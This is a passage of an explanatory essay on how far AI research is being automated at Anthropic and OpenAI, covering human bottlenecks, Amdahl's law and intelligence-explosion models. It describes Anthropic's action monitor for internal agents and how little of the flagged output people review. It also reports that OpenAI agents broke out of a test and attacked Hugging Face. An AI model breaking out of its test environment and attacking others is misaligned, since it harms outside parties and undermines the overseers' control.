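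Both observations are correct, but they are stronger evidence against the idea that human-level AI would automatically lead to an intelligence explosion than against a self-improvement loop that people build on purpose. Developers now train and test AI systems specifically on programming and AI research, so they are trying to produce the ability that Walsh says will not appear by itself. The threshold would then be the point at which machines become good enough at that work, which may be above or below the general human level.

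His objection from diminishing returns is the most relevant to the planning limit. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, he notes, the total never exceeds twice the starting level. The arithmetic is right, and it is a simpler version of what happens in Naam's model. But whether such a limit would matter depends on how high it is and what the starting level measures. Twice the ability of one average engineer would change little, while twice the ability of the whole research community would leave people far behind.

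Improvements in intelligence can have enormous consequences even with diminishing returns. Gwern gives the example of animal brains, where a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat, but nobody thinks that intelligence has risen in the same proportion. Additional neurons probably brought smaller and smaller gains, yet humans went to the moon and changed the whole planet. The comparison suggests that machines could greatly affect the world long before they reached their limit, though it doesn't show where that limit is.

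## Where people still limit the development of AI

By late 2026 machines were doing a large part of AI research, but no company had reported a system that could do all of it. How much people still slow the work down depends on which parts of it they have kept. A team that wants to improve an AI model has to do roughly six things:

1. Choose a question, such as why the model makes mistakes in long calculations.
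2. Design an experiment that could answer it.
3. Write the code.
4. Run the experiment and fix whatever breaks.
5. Judge what the result means and whether to trust it.
6. Decide what to build into the next model, and whether to release it.

Most of the detailed evidence about these steps comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see things that outsiders can't but also sell the models they are measuring.

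### What the companies measured

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains Epoch AI's scale, on which these figures are based. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where a system would find a problem, work out what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D was at AL3 or above, but none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

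"Leads" therefore means less at AL4 than it normally does. A person who leads a project usually has some say in what the project is, but at AL4 somebody else has already chosen the task and written the prompt.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so Claude was in effect grading accounts of its own work. If the ratings were too generous by a constant amount, the index's level would be too high but its rise would still be real. The rise would be less certain if employees also changed how they wrote about their work as they used Claude more.

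OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth by usage were each using more than $7,000. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure gives the same weight to hours agents spend on hopeless approaches as to hours that lead to a solution.

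### Writing the code and running it

Machines have taken over more of the coding than of any other step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their value.

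Many of Anthropic's employees thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by June, though they did not all agree. In one case, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut a type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in their heads. Here a machine got past the planning limit on a job that consisted of many small repairs.

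Agents also do much of the work of running experiments. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic thought this would normally have taken two or three days. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

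Over six months, more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

### Designing experiments

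Whether machines can design experiments depends largely on whether someone has given them a score to improve. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the result is no reason to expect real training to become 52 times faster, but the comparison with a person is still fair.

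A harder test from the same year gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which was to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the attempts like this:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's score on its own and the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80 points, recovering a quarter of the gap would mean scoring 65. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which proposed and tested their own hypotheses and shared their findings with one another, recovered 97%.

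The agents needed a total of 800 hours, probably about ten times as long as the two people spent, though the computing cost only about $18,000. The method they found did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's commercial large models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. So the experiment shows that agents can design experiments well when they can check their own progress, much as AlphaEvolve can improve a program it can score.

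Agents did worse when researchers judged the result. In a test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents worked on the same questions as two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the agents' work. Two papers are a very small sample, and the researchers may have preferred their own approach. Still, this is a better test of independent research than asking agents to raise a score, because most of the work of research is deciding what would count as a good answer.

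### Choosing questions and judging results

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using another classification from Epoch AI. In January most of the output was code. By August every category had grown, particularly technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a very small share. This fits the view that people still make the high-level choices, although the measure understates how much planning agents do, because OpenAI counted tokens and deciding to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than writing its code.

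Anthropic tested judgement more directly. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

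These are moments when the person is known to have chosen badly, so a model had a good chance of doing better. Anthropic checked this with 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would beat the researcher about 42% of the time overall. Nobody has measured how common each kind is. Even if such a model would be a poor replacement for the researcher, it could still be a very useful adviser because it is often right when the researcher is wrong.

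Choosing the next step in a session is also much easier than choosing a research programme. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic reports that Claude is still far behind people at choosing goals, and that people are still better at knowing which results to trust.

It also gives a reason to think this may matter less than it seems. New ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. The argument is plausible for work that improves existing methods, but it is less reassuring about what happens when those methods stop improving, because further progress would then require one of the rare new ideas.

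### Why the remaining human work sets the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and machines learn to do the work that used to fill 80 of them. If they do it instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so it runs five times as fast. No further improvement on those 80 days of work can make it any faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about programs that run partly on many processors at once, and engineers now call it *Amdahl's law*. If machines speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, then

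overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Brooks used the same reasoning in his argument about accidental complexity in software.

| Share of the work machines speed up | Overall speed-up if they are ten times as fast | Overall speed-up if they are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If machines do their tasks instantly, raising the share of tasks automated from 90% to 95% doubles the speed of the whole process, as much as going from nothing to 50%. The last few tasks left to people therefore have a disproportionate effect on speed, and full automation could bring a sudden jump even if each step towards it was small.

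The share in the formula is a share of the time the work takes. Anthropic's 80% is the wrong number to use there because it is a share of code, and engineers also spend time on meetings, planning and waiting for results. Companies can also change how much human work each project needs. For example, a team could run all ten possible experiments instead of thinking hard about which to run, which needs less human judgement but more computing power. But automating one task can also create more human work elsewhere, as has happened with code review.

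Anthropic suggests that setting direction makes up only a single-digit percentage of the work. If setting direction were the only thing slowing its research, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of more than ten times. The best outside estimate is that its models are improving about twice as fast as before. Claude still needs time and supervision for the rest of the work, but the difference is large enough to suggest that other things are also slowing the research.

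### Judgement, checking and computing power

People who say that humans are the bottleneck in AI research may mean either that machines choose badly or that people can't check the machines' work quickly enough. These two limits have different remedies. A third limit, a shortage of computing power for experiments, would remain even if no people were involved.

Better training might remove the limit on judgement, but judgement is hard to train because researchers often learn only months later whether a question was worth asking, and even then can't tell how a different question would have turned out. The test of next steps suggests that models are improving at small decisions that someone can assess by the end of the day, but it is weaker evidence about large ones.

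Checking is limited by how quickly people can read code and understand how it affects everything else. Suppose that engineers used to spend an hour a day reviewing their colleagues' code. If everyone now produces eight times as much, and reviewing a line takes as long as before, the reviews fill an eight-hour day. Anthropic has found that human review has become a new bottleneck, and Claude now also reads every proposed change before it can enter the codebase. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. This is an improvement, because people had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds.

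Supervising the agents raises the same problem on a larger scale. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system goes through the records afterwards and picks out about 100,000 a week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of those.

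Unlike poor judgement, slow checking doesn't have to slow a company down, because the company can check less. Competition gives it a reason to do so, but it would then find mistakes later, perhaps after building the next model on top of them. Checking can slow research considerably when people take it seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. It shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with tighter restrictions, and stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

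The limit on computing power is separate from the limits of the human brain. Experiments on large models take chips and time, and a more intelligent researcher would waste less of both but could rarely do without either. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, so a company that trained every model from scratch, one after another, could produce about four generations a year even if design took no time. Companies can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a finished model.

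OpenAI's restrictions in August inadvertently showed how scarce computing is. After the company confined Astra to more secure research environments, the number of chips working on models of that class fell by 59% within a week. More work on other models quickly offset about 85% of that fall, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips.

These limits also affect one another. Anthropic's employees now have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. If a laboratory can run 100 experiments a week and its staff suggest 150, choosing carelessly does little harm. But if agents suggest 10,000, the laboratory can run only 1% of them, and its results depend almost entirely on which ones it picks. A shortage of chips therefore makes good judgement, the ability machines currently lack most, more valuable.

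The shortage of computing matters less if better thinking can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if more of one can make up for less of the other, and *complements* if each is of little use without the other. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing at four AI companies to estimate which description fits AI research. Researchers and computing looked like substitutes under the simpler of two reasonable methods, but like complements under the other, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to learn about the largest models. Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled. They write that the limited data suggest better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the models.

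### How much faster AI development has become

In November 2026 METR published the first detailed outside study of how much AI was speeding up research at a leading company. At Anthropic's invitation, METR's researchers examined internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Zvi's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, though the true figure could be between about 1.3 and 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

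Estimates in the reports that Anthropic published with two of its recent models were similar or slightly lower. Zvi gives them as about 1.7 times and at least 1.5 times. Anthropic's figures for code and for the output of its staff are higher, but they measure different things:

| What people measured | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Output that research staff thought they gained from AI, March 2026 | 4 times |
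| Speed at which models improve, METR's estimate | about 2 times |

The second figure comes from a poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about their effect in 2026, but the programmers' error is a good reason to distrust anyone's estimate of their own speed.

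Amdahl's law also predicts that speeding up one task will speed up the whole process by less. For example, speeding up 57% of the work eightfold and leaving the rest unchanged would roughly double the overall speed. An eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with a doubling in progress, though this doesn't show that coding makes up 57% of AI research.

METR's study is more independent than a company report, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic removed a great deal of the evidence before publication. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the conclusions harder to verify, and said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have helped others to speed up. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment that no bottleneck it saw was likely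 to prevent further acceleration.

According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. This agrees with the evidence on individual steps. AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress, or come close to it, while people still made the decisions that mattered most.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

A doubling of speed does not by itself mean that an intelligence explosion has begun. Companies were also buying more chips every year, and progress that depends on those purchases will slow if money or electricity runs out. Tom Cunningham and his co-authors therefore ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

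Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models make researchers more productive, more productive researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. Each link can weaken the effect. For example, a much better model might help researchers only a little, or researchers might find many improvements that hardly affect the next model. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links to find how much of an initial gain remains after one pass through the loop. They then account for whether earlier discoveries make new ones harder or easier to find, as in the growth equation.

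To put numbers on this, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that engineers report, they estimated that each point had added only about 9% since coding agents appeared. These gains compound, so ten points would multiply productivity by about 2.4 at 9% per point and by about 4 at 15%.

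Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It depends on engineers' accounts of their own productivity, which may be too high. If they are, the loop is even further from sustaining itself. But the researchers also found that the effect of each point had been growing, so an average over the whole period could understate the effect for the latest models. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

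They also distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help with AI research, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. A system could keep getting better at improving AI software, and at tests of that ability, while improving much more slowly at medicine or law. A loop that improved only narrow capabilities could produce systems that were excellent at designing AI software but fell far short of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

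### What full automation could do

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if machines could do all the steps. Their paper has 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They expect AI to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it.

They estimate that if AI systems reached the level of expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Even if software kept improving only at its present pace, this artificial workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But chips that run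 artificial researchers can't run those researchers' experiments at the same time, so a company with millions of artificial researchers and few chips left over couldn't test most of their ideas.

To work out how fast progress would then be, they cite central estimates for three areas of AI research that software efficiency doubles between 1.2 and 1.9 times each time research effort doubles. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

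Both conditions are hard to meet. The paper lists four things that could prevent this: diminishing returns, shortages of computing and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion, but call the evidence on computing mixed. They say nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that the gains so far are too small to start an explosion. Their calculation is best read as an estimate of how much the remaining limits matter. If people and chips stopped being bottlenecks, the known rate of diminishing returns would probably not keep progress slow.

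### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path. AI systems would first speed up programming while people checked the results, then take over parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally carry out whole projects alone. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly at the second stage.

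One researcher at an AI company thought the final stage would follow easily, since a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development). The evidence from 2026 only partly supports this. Models became very good at coding, and research at Anthropic got faster. But coding ability was not enough to satisfy the researchers who judged the agents' work for Kirgis and colleagues, and companies still report the largest gap in choosing goals.

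The interviewees disagreed most about what comes after automation. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers had seen more of the latest systems but also had more reason to believe in what they were building, so it is hard to say whose view deserves more weight. The sample may lean towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, about one in seven of whom agreed to take part, and found many of them through publications on the subject or personal contacts.

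Several interviewees expected computing power to be the scarce resource. In ten of the interviews, people pointed out that chips being used to serve customers can't also be used for research, and one thought that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a company would gain a great deal by keeping its best research models for itself, and of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to do this. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell how much of the work people still did.

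A professor in the study expected that once machines could carry out complete projects, "the human will become the bottleneck", and that companies would try by all means to remove the humans. Companies can do this even if machines never match people's judgement. They need only decide that a faster process is worth somewhat worse decisions and less checking.
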